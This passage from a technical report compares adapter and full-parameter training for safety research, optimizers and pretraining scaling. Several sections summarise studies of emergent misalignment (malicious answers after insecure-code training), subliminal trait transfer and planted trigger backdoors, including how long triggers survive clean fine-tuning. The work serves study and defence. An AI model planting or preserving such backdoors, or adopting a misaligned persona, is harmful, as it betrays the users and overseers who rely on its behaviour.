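Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow harmful data. In the original case, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) states the usual view that the effect is robust across model families, sizes and training methods.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure coding answers, with rank-32 adapters and with full-parameter training, then asked eight questions unrelated to code. Over four repeats, the adapter-trained chat models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully trained ones 0.3%. The rate for the fully trained models was not clearly higher than for models trained on secure code. When they trained on bad medical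 advice instead, in a single run of each kind, the rates were 25.1% with adapters and 22.1% with full training. A study that used only adapters would have overestimated the rate for full training about tenfold on the insecure code, but only slightly on the medical advice.

They also checked whether poor training explained the full-parameter result. At a lower learning rate, where training loss matched the adapter's, the fully trained model still gave only 6 misaligned answers in 800, compared with 2 for the secure-code control.

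Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a separate skill for insecure code, so training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has, whereas a larger adapter can learn the narrow skill. Consistent with this, the adapter's weight changes pointed towards their measured persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance, compared with 1.4 times for full-parameter training. But this pattern disappeared when they used a persona direction built from independent data, so the explanation is plausible but far from settled.

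The exception may be specific to the model, so a company can't assume that its own model will behave like Qwen. One of five repeats of the adapter training showed almost no effect, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had no peak at low rank. GPT-4o does become misaligned after training on insecure code, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that training changes all the weights.

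#### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. For example, a teacher model told to love wolves writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts naming the wolf as its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After LoRA training, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full-parameter training.

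*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) weakens the claim in that title. In a different Qwen model, with ten times as many number sequences, the effect was nearly as strong at rank 256 as at rank 8. Students of a cat-loving teacher also still produced cats more often than the original model there after full-parameter training. The effect is therefore probably not just an artifact of LoRA, but results from one adapter rank are not enough to infer its size under full-parameter training.

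#### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers test it by retraining the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns. Adapters seem good enough for this test. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), adapters recovered the lost knowledge faster and more completely than full-parameter training did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tried four unlearning methods with adapters of ranks 8 to 64 and found that, as with full-parameter training, unlearning mostly altered the strongest components of the model's activations, and retraining restored those components most.

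Adapter training and full training differ in their side effects, because an adapter's low rank limits how much unlearning can damage the model's other knowledge. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) ran an existing method, IDK Tuning, with full-parameter training, and the model's scores on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to around 0.1 or below. An adapter result isn't evidence that a method is harmless if the company plans to apply it to all the weights.

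#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in three language models that classify text, then trained the models on clean data. The table shows how often a rare-word trigger still worked afterwards. SST-2 and CR are sets of reviews that the models label as positive or negative.

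| Model and clean data | After adapter training | After full-parameter training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 99.7% | 77.6% |
| BERT, CR | 92.6% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 99.7% | 13.8% |
| RoBERTa, CR | 99.9% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 100% | 33.7% |
| LLaMA, CR | 100% | 99.6% |

Ordinary accuracy was similar under both methods, so it did not reveal the difference. On a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the trigger survived both kinds of training almost every time.

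Luong and Chen argue that the adapter's strength matters more than its rank. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that an adapter *sBA* overrides the trigger once

*s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_W / σ_BA)*

where σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of *W* and *BA*. The number ρ_bd measures how hard the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff how strongly the adapter favours the right label after subtracting the trigger's influence on it. If the two are equal and σ_W is 20 times σ_BA, the adapter needs a multiplier above 20. When the researchers scaled up a finished adapter, the backdoor kept working until the multiplier was large enough and then failed abruptly, as the formula predicts. Very large multipliers also damaged ordinary accuracy.

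The improved method, RoRA, removes far more backdoors, but it randomly drops parts of *W* in training, penalises overlap with *W*'s directions, and sets the multiplier from σ_W. A researcher using an adapter-based interface can do none of this without help from the server. The models tested are also small and old by current standards, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model. But adapter experiments on a frontier model might still err in the same direction, making a backdoor look more durable than it would be under full-parameter training.

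#### Hidden behaviours

Some auditors look for hidden behaviours by training a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and seeing how quickly it learns. In four of the five models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), training 5% of the parameters brought out the hidden behaviour about as often as training all of them.

Models that behave alike can still differ internally, though. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, taught small models the same quirks by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the quirks appeared about equally often. Tools that read activations still found the quirks much more easily in some versions than in others. The study compared training objectives and data, not adapters with full-parameter training, but its results are a reason to be careful about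 drawing conclusions from the activations of a model trained with an adapter.

### Full-parameter training behind the same calls

A researcher can avoid the adapter's limits without receiving the weights. With Fireworks' Training API, which is now generally available, the researcher makes the same Tinker-style calls, but the server updates the whole model. In an earlier private preview, selected customers requested full training by setting the LoRA rank to 0.

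Full-parameter training requires dedicated hardware. Fireworks sells adapter training by the token on shared machines, but for full-parameter training a customer must consult the company first, then rent machines by the GPU-hour. One good technical reason for the difference is memory. Sampling from a model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Full-parameter training also has to hold gradients and Adam's averages, which brings the total to four numbers per weight. At 4 bytes each, that comes to 1.6 terabytes before counting activations.

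Full-parameter training also takes more arithmetic than adapter training. For an *n* × *n* matrix, one forward and backward pass takes about 3*n*² multiplications per token with full-parameter training and 2*n*² + 6*nr* with a rank-*r* adapter. At *n* = 8,192 and *r* = 32, the adapter needs 67% as many.

The loss of batching may be the biggest drawback of full training for a company with hundreds of researchers. Many adapters can share one copy of the base model, so a server can process several people's requests in the same batch. Fully trained models share no weights, so the server needs a separate copy of each. In reinforcement learning, the server must also send the new weights to the sampling machines as training proceeds. Fireworks sends only a compressed difference between the old and new versions, which cuts the traffic by up to a factor of ten.

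If a company with a secret model offered full-parameter training, it could no longer let researchers download what they had trained. According to Fireworks' documentation, a base snapshot from this kind of training contains the model's weights. The company would have to keep those files on its server and protect another complete model for every saved run.

The interface still rules out the other kinds of research, because its calls return no more information than before and users still can't access the model's code. The preview's update step accepted only settings for Adam, which excludes optimizers designed for full matrices. Runs also start from an existing model, so researchers can't train from random weights.

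### When to recheck an adapter result

Since full-parameter runs are expensive, a company will want to save them for results that are likely to change. Any of these is a reason to do one:

- The dataset is large for the adapter. Twice the number of trainable parameters gives a generous upper limit in tokens, and trouble can start well below it.
- The result moves with the rank or the learning rate. Trying several ranks needs no extra access, and in the insecure-code experiment the trend across ranks pointed towards the full-parameter answer.
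- Training appeared to do nothing, as when a backdoor survives or different rewards give equal scores.
- The effect is something the training data doesn't openly demonstrate, such as hostility after lessons in coding.
- The claim is about what training leaves undamaged.
- The company will use the finding to predict its own production training, and that training changes every weight.

The recheck should use the same data and prompts, with a learning rate chosen separately for each method. It should also compare the models at similar training loss, because otherwise a difference may only mean that one model learned less. One run per method isn't enough when the effect is small. If Drake and Eberstadt had run only their least typical adapter repeat, they would have found no difference between the methods.

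## Architecture changes and new optimizers

Full-parameter training removes the adapter's limits on how the weights can change, but code running next to the weights on the server still determines what is computed with them and how a gradient becomes an update. Architecture researchers want to rewrite the code for the computation, and optimizer researchers the code for the update rule.

Most research on new architectures and optimizers doesn't use a protected model, although both fields look like strong cases for full access to one. Researchers usually test their ideas by training small models from random weights, so the harder question is whether the results hold for large ones.

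### Two changes to the forward pass

Attention is the step in which a token draws information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query *q* from the token's activations *x* and a key *k* from an earlier token's activations *y*. The score then sets how strongly one draws on the other:

1. *q = W_q x*
2. *k = W_k y*
3. *score = q·k / √d*

Here *d* is the length of each list. The open model OLMo 2 (2025) adds a line between steps 2 and 3 that divides *q* and *k* each by its own magnitude, then applies learned scaling factors. This change, called QK-norm, stops the scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four differences between OLMo 2 and older Llama-style models.

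An adapter can change *W_q* and *W_k*, but no values in those matrices can replace the missing QK-norm step. Suppose two inputs produce the queries (3, 0) and (0, 4). QK-norm turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input halfway between them produces (1.5, 2), which becomes (0.6, 0.8). A matrix that sends the first two inputs to (1, 0) and (0, 1) must send the halfway input to (0.5, 0.5), which points in a different direction. The adapter's rank makes no difference, so full-parameter training of the same matrices would fail too.

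Volkova and colleagues' OLMo-style models also use grouped-query attention, in which three query heads share one set of keys and values. An adapter of high enough rank could copy this behaviour by making the three heads' key and value matrices identical. But the server would still compute and store all three sets, so the adapter would not reduce the number of keys and values stored during text generation, which is the purpose of grouped-query attention.

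Routing in a mixture-of-experts model raises the same problem. The router multiplies a token's activations by a matrix to get a raw score ℓ for each expert. Many models then apply a softmax, which makes each expert's weight proportional to exp(ℓ). *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA models that use the sigmoid *σ*(ℓ) instead. The largest sends each token to 6 of 512 experts.

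Only one line of code changes, but it affects how work is divided among the chosen experts. The table shows the effect of raising one expert's raw score while another's stays at zero.

| Raw scores | Ratio of weights, softmax | Ratio of weights, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 and 0 | 54.6 | 2.0 |

An adapter on the router can change the raw scores, but they remain a linear function of the activations. If the activations move in equal steps, the gap between two raw scores therefore also changes in equal steps. To reproduce the sigmoid column, a softmax router would need gaps of 0, 0.57 and 0.67, which no linear function can produce because the steps are unequal.

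Other parts of the design are even less accessible through these interfaces. Increasing the number of experts from 128, as in NVIDIA's smaller model, to 512 requires matrices that the smaller model doesn't contain. Khona and colleagues also add a small penalty to the loss when too many tokens go to the same few experts. A researcher can't write this penalty as a custom loss function, because the penalty depends on router scores and the function receives only log-probabilities.

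A company could add either change to its server as an option, but switching it on in a finished model would be a poor test. The model's weights were trained for the old computation, so the model would get worse at first however good the new design is. A fair comparison requires training both versions from scratch.

### What Adam's settings can imitate

Optimizer researchers can do a little more through the interface. For each trainable number *θ* with gradient *g*, Adam computes:

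1. *m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g*
2. *v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²*
3. *m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)* and *v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)*
4. *θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ*

*t* is the step number, *η* the learning rate, *λ* the weight decay and *ε* a small stabilising constant. Line 3 corrects for the two averages starting at zero. The last term pulls *θ* towards zero separately from the gradient, as in Tinker. PyTorch's *Adam* by default adds *λθ* to the gradient instead, so the same weight decay setting can give different results in Tinker and PyTorch's *Adam*.

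Extreme settings turn Adam into simpler optimizers. With both betas at zero, *m̂* is *g* and *√v̂* is |*g*|, so the update becomes *ηg* / (|*g*| + *ε*). This is nearly sign descent, which moves each parameter by *η* in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of its gradient's size. Tinkex, a third-party client, lists Tinker's default *ε* as 10⁻¹². At that value, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces 99.99% of the full step.

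When *ε* is instead much larger than *√v̂*, the update is close to (*η*/*ε*)*m̂*, which is gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of *η*/*ε*. If no gradient exceeds 0.01, setting *ε* to 1 makes the approximation accurate to within 1%. Setting *β₁* to zero as well removes the momentum. Weight decay scales with *η* rather than *η*/*ε*, so a researcher who sets *ε* to 1,000 and multiplies *η* by 1,000 to compensate must also divide *λ* by 1,000 to keep the decay unchanged.

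Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams* gives no permitted ranges, so it is unclear whether Tinker accepts such values. A researcher could check by setting the betas and weight decay to zero, training on a different batch at each step, and exporting the adapter before and after the second step. If the server accepted the zeros, nearly every entry of *B* will have moved by *η*. Comparing exports from before and after the first step wouldn't work, because the correction in line 3 makes the entries move by about *η* in that step whatever the betas are.

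Many published optimizers cannot be run through these interfaces. Lion, for instance, uses the sign of a blend of past and present gradients. Adam comes closest to this with *β₂* set to zero, but it then divides the average gradient by the size of the latest one, so the step can become very large when the latest gradient is small.

Even a perfect imitation would apply the rule to *B* and *A*, which isn't the same as applying it to *W*. In full-parameter training, for example, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, but with an adapter it pulls *BA* towards zero, which moves the model back towards its original behaviour. It also acts on both factors, as Anson, Houghton and Milsom (2026) point out in *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters*. If *ηλ* is 0.01, each factor shrinks by 1% per step and their product by 1.99%.

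### Muon needs the whole matrix

Muon is the newer optimizer that has come furthest in replacing Adam. NVIDIA names the large open models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among those trained with it. Muon keeps a running average *M* of the gradient for a whole weight matrix and orthogonalizes it before each update. Orthogonalizing keeps the directions *u* and *v* in the singular value decomposition of *M* but sets every strength *σ* to 1, which gives

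*u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Computing the decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a few matrix multiplications, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. Embedding and output layers are usually still trained with Adam.

The matrix *M* with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has strength 10 in the direction (1, 1) and only 0.1 in the direction (1, −1). Sign descent treats each entry separately and returns a matrix of ones, which loses the weak direction. Muon returns the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves the weights equally in both directions. No choice of Adam settings can do this, because Adam updates each entry using only that entry's own gradients.

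An adapter can't reproduce Muon's update to a full weight matrix either. One update changes the adapter's product from *BA* to (*B* + *δB*)(*A* + *δA*). Both products have rank at most *r*, so their difference has rank at most 2*r*. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and an adapter of rank 32, the update can contain at most 64 directions, while Muon's update to the full matrix usually contains all 8,192.

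The common workaround is to run Muon on *B* and *A* separately, but this is a different algorithm. Equal strengths within *δB* and within *δA* don't produce equal strengths in the change to *BA*. The result also depends on how the product is split between *B* and *A*. For example, doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves the model unchanged. Muon ignores the size of the gradient, so it computes the same *δB* and *δA*, but the contribution *δB·A* is now half as large and *B·δA* twice as large. *LoRA meets Riemannion* (2025) warns that one factor often dominates the update.

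Anson and colleagues' version, sMuon, comes closer. It orthogonalizes the part of the gradient that the current adapter can express, then finds the *δB* and *δA* whose combined effect is nearest to the result. The table compares sMuon with two alternatives on HumanEval, a coding test, and in a separate experiment that trained a 162-million-parameter model from scratch and merged the adapter into the weights every 500 steps.

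| Optimizer for the adapter | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B | HumanEval, Moonlight-16B | Final loss from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 54.9% | 49.4% | 3.83 |
| Muon on *B* and *A* separately | 20.1% | 57.9% | 3.70 |
| sMuon | 51.8% | 54.9% | 3.66 |

Some of the coding differences may come from noise or unstable training, but they are large enough to show that "Muon with an adapter" isn't a single method. The base model may also matter, since Moonlight was pretrained with Muon and Qwen with AdamW, which is Adam with the separate weight decay described above.

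sMuon needs only the adapter and its gradients, and at rank 32 it took about 9 milliseconds of a 1.4-second training step. A company could easily include it in a server-side menu of optimizers. Researchers would then learn how to train adapters better, but not whether Muon would be the better choice for pretraining the next model. The same is true of Tinker's own Dimuon, because Tinker trains only adapters.

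### Do small-model gains survive scaling?

The main evidence for choosing a pretraining optimizer comes from models trained from scratch. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs. They tuned each optimizer separately because weak baselines had inflated earlier claims of speedup. In one widely copied recipe, correcting only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

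| Model size | Speedup of the best optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | up to 1.4× |
| 0.3 and 0.5 billion | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |
| 7 billion (predicted, Muon only) | slightly worse than AdamW |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer outperformed AdamW on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 66.98% compared with AdamW's 67.15%. If this trend continued, a company that chose its optimizer based on small tests would gain nothing at full size.

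Later work suggests that the trend is largely a tuning problem. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found a steady speedup of about 1.4× for Muon and two similar optimizers. The speedup depended on scaling the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the models grew wider. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. A small tuning mistake is enough to hide the gain because loss improves so slowly with compute that a 2% error in the loss can look like a 40% difference in compute.

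The Stanford group behind the original benchmark has taken a similar approach. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking gains to standard, constant weight decay. They replace it with Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. In a summary of the work, they report a 20–30% advantage over weight decay.

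The prediction for 7 billion parameters also comes from an unreliable method, which fits separate scaling laws (formulas that predict loss from model size and data) to AdamW and Muon. Volkova and colleagues found that such fits are unstable. When they left out one run at a time, one of AdamW's fitted constants came out as 4,966 with an error of 4,612. Using a more stable formula, they estimated that training on one token with Muon is worth training on 2.08 tokens with AdamW in OLMo-style models and 1.41 in Llama-style ones. The two families were also trained on different data, so the architecture may not explain the difference.

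In the largest tests so far, Khona and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on subsets of 1 or 3 trillion tokens, and found that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. They were studying very large batches, which AdamW handles badly, so the results don't clearly refute the earlier prediction. But they make it hard to argue that the gains vanish as models grow.

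In their experiments, the standard version of SOAP also became unstable with large batches and its loss spiked, so the team had to change the algorithm. Small-scale tests would probably have missed this problem. A small model without experts also can't reproduce the imbalance in how many tokens different parts of a mixture-of-experts model process. If each token goes to 6 of 512 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 1.2 million, while the attention layers process all 100 million.

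An optimizer that needs fewer tokens may not train a model in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. But on language models, AdamW did better for the same training time, because the reference version of Muon spent over half the time on the optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work that gets such overhead below 10%, so AdamW's lead probably reflects small models and unoptimised code.

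Overall, the evidence supports using small models to choose which optimizers to test at large scale, but not to predict the exact gain. The large-scale test involves training a new model, so it doesn't require access to the existing model's weights.

Fine-tuning is the exception, because the best optimizer can depend on how the protected model was pretrained. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with Muon on a large dataset solved 33.8% of a set of maths problems after fine-tuning with Muon, and 30.8% after fine-tuning with AdamW. Models that used AdamW for both stages solved 27.8%. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, report that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning once there is enough pretraining data, and that larger models need less data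 per parameter for this. These results are hard to reconcile, and since the reversal depends on scale, tests on a small stand-in could easily favour the wrong optimizer. A company choosing an optimizer to fine-tune its protected model should test that model, with the server running both optimizers.

### How much progress comes from architecture

The harm from restricting architecture research also depends on how much that research contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took 1/22,000 as much computing. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, which is less than the top models used.

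| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older kind of network, to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply. Architecture has the largest share in this table because of one invention, the 2017 transformer. When the team reversed four later improvements to a modern transformer, including its activation function and position encoding, the older version improved with scale at almost the same rate. Most of the individual changes they tested gave gains of less than 2×.

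Some evidence suggests that architecture accounts for a minority of AI progress since the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on combinations of each year's published model recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12.0× gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, recipes account for about a third of the combined gain, and they include optimizers and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also suggests that most software progress may come from data, but warns that changing the assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

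Model design may be starting to matter more. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as mainly a period of scaling up, but cites DeepSeek's new form of attention, Google's Gemma 3n and the spread of the Muon optimizer as signs of this change.

All these measurements come from small models, so they probably understate the importance of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to larger scales. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. Patel and Han argue that model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Their method shows little or no benefit from either of the attention changes described earlier. QK-norm may help only at larger scale, and grouped-query attention saves memory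 during generation, which they didn't measure.

Small tests can understate the advantage of a new architecture. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, and the gap kept widening with more compute. A company can therefore withhold its protected weights from architecture researchers with little harm to their work, as long as it gives them enough compute to train their own models. Testing the few ideas whose value appears only at scale will require runs so large that the company has to protect the resulting weights too.

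## Pretraining and scaling experiments

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model that starts with random weights learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Adapter-based interfaces cannot support it. But pretraining researchers run most of their experiments on small models, so they usually need neither the interface nor the protected weights.

### Why pretraining doesn't fit

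Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training the company's base model, MAI-Base-1, from random weights on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 GPUs. The model is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which each token uses 34.7 billion.

Tinker can't start training from random weights. Even if it could, an adapter couldn't absorb the 30 trillion tokens used in Microsoft's run, because adapters already fall behind full-parameter training at 20 billion.

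Starting from an existing model also fixes choices that pretraining researchers want to vary, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Microsoft's tokenizer has 200,019 possible tokens, and the model stores 6,656 weights for each, so about 1.3 billion weights are tied to this tokenizer. Switching to a different one would require retraining them.

The order of the data matters too. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares models trained with images as a tenth of their total tokens, but introduced at different points. The models scored 43.8 on visual reasoning when images were included from the start, 40.7 when they were added halfway through, and 39.0 when they were added after 80% of training. Images also made up a larger share of the data when they were added later, so timing may not fully explain the difference. Someone with only a finished text model could not test the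 two earlier starting points.

The code that distributes work across GPUs can change an experiment's findings. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's teams both trained mixture-of-experts models with a loss that penalised uneven use of experts. Microsoft's team found that the choice of penalty formula mattered much less than whether tokens per expert were counted over the whole batch or separately on each machine. Comparisons of balancing methods could also come out differently when experts had limited capacity and dropped the tokens that didn't fit. Researchers need to be able to edit this code to study these effects.

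### How a scaling experiment works

No company can afford to try dozens of recipes at full size. Researchers instead train a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size, and use it to predict the large run:

1. Choose a family of models in which one number sets the size. In Microsoft's family, this is the number of layers.
2. Train several sizes with the same recipe and the same number of tokens per parameter.
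3. Fit a curve to the results, usually *L = AC^(−α) + E*. Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. *A* and *α* are fitted constants.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run and read off the loss.

To test a change, researchers retrain the ladder with it and work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Microsoft divides this by the compute the new recipe used and calls the result the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the old recipe would have needed 30% more compute than the new one.

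Compute is a more useful unit than loss here because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an *α* of 0.091 for one family of models, so ten times the compute removes only 19% of the loss above *E*.

The gain can also depend on whether the team measures arithmetic or training time. Microsoft compared its layout, which puts experts in every other layer, with one that puts them in every layer. The best version of the alternative had a gain of 1.03 in arithmetic but 0.82 in training time on Microsoft's own machines, so someone who couldn't time the training would have picked the slower design.

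Small runs must also reproduce the large run's data shortages. Suppose a source of 1 trillion tokens supplies a tenth of a 30-trillion-token run. The large model will read that source three times, while a small model trained on 260 billion tokens will read only a fraction of it once, so the source will look better than it is. Cutting the source to about 8.7 billion tokens for the small run makes it repeat three times there too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this kind of adjustment data-limited subsampling, and the model's developers require a ladder test for every change to the pretraining recipe.

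### How small the ladder is

The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, which makes six. In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the parameters that each token uses.

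For MAI-Base-1, this gives 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft compared expert layouts on the four smallest model sizes in its ladder. It runs most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, and the table is based on an assumed 100.

| Layers | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Compute | Share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.365 billion | 36.5 billion | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
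| 18 | 0.76 billion | 76 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| 24 | 1.5 billion | 150 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 260 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| All four | | | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 0.09% |
| Final run | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

If the final run took 100 days, the same machines could train all four small models in a little over two hours at the same efficiency. To forecast the final run itself, researchers should train the small models on as many tokens per parameter as the large one, about 865. Even then, the four small models would use about 0.8% as much compute as the final run.

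Forecasts from small models can be very accurate. Marin, an open research project, registered a prediction of the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, before training it. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Accuracy depends heavily on the fitting method, though. *Meta Models* (2026) used Delphi's 81 smallest runs to predict seven larger ones. A standard formula was off by 0.149 on average, while the Delphi team's forecast was off by 0.018.

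Predictions also get worse when the large run differs from the ladder. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the longest ladder run at one model size had about 10 tokens per parameter. The curve overestimated the loss by around 1% for every run at about 130 tokens per parameter. That error is small enough for planning a run, but because the curve is so shallow, it is too large for choosing between similar recipes.

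The models in these experiments are so weak that stealing them would gain a thief little. The largest one in the table was trained on less than 1% of the text used to train the final model, and anyone can download better small models for free. A company can therefore let its scaling researchers read, edit and copy every model they train, as long as they work on machines that hold no frontier weights.

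These researchers still know a great deal that the company wants to keep secret, and restricting access to the weights doesn't change that. Someone who leaves with the architecture, the data mixture and the fitted curves can't run the company's best model, but has a good idea of how to build one.

### What does need the largest models

The engineers who start the final training run, watch it and restart it after failures have to run code on the machines that hold the weights, and an interface can't replace that access.

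Microsoft's scaling ladder goes up to a model with 35.6 billion parameters used per token, slightly more than the final model has. Trained on 100 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would take 12% of the final run's compute and would be well worth stealing. A company could give a test model the same protection as a product if its training compute exceeds a threshold, perhaps 1% of the compute behind the company's best model. The company would also have to test what models below the threshold can do, because better data can make a model more capable than others trained with the same compute.

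#### Intermediate checkpoints

A checkpoint from late in the final run is nearly as valuable as the finished model, so the company has to protect it. How much access researchers need depends on how they plan to use it.

Forecasting requires only the loss at each checkpoint. Bu and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters over the whole course of training. The curve predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout training to within 0.5%. A run's operators can share such losses as a short list of numbers.

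Losses measured halfway through training can mislead comparisons between recipes. In the *ArchSpace* runs, models with lower learning rates had lower losses for most of training, but a model with a higher rate had the lowest loss after the final stage, when the learning rate falls. A fair comparison therefore required finishing every run.

Listing checkpoints as base models is enough for studying when a behaviour appeared, as in the reward-seeking study. Branching is harder to support, because a team continues training separate copies of one late checkpoint on different datasets. Companies use branching to test data for mid-training, a later stage with a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Microsoft's mid-training used 3.55 trillion tokens, far too many for an adapter. A full-parameter service could run the branches if it accepted the checkpoint and the team's data, but the company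 would then have to protect every branch.

#### Effects that appear only at scale

According to Microsoft, the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows, but they can also increase. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a method in which a model starts small and gains parameters during training. Its estimated advantage over ordinary training is 1.6× at 10²⁰ operations and 2.7× at 10²⁵. The largest test used 1.23 × 10²¹ operations, so the 2.7× figure is an extrapolation to about 8,000 times that compute. A company would want a much larger test before relying on that figure.

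Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Microsoft tracks the loss on private text partly because models learn to answer multiple-choice questions only at a surprisingly large scale. Some forecasts of test scores work. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), a series of small models trained with 3.2% of the target model's compute predicted its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with an error of 1.3%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a simple formula with two fitted constants predicts test scores for models of up to 17 billion parameters. But if none of the small models shows a behaviour, there is no trend to extend. This is the case for several of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

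### Safety research that changes the pretraining data

Safety researchers also pretrain models, often to find out what happens when a model never reads certain text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the training data.

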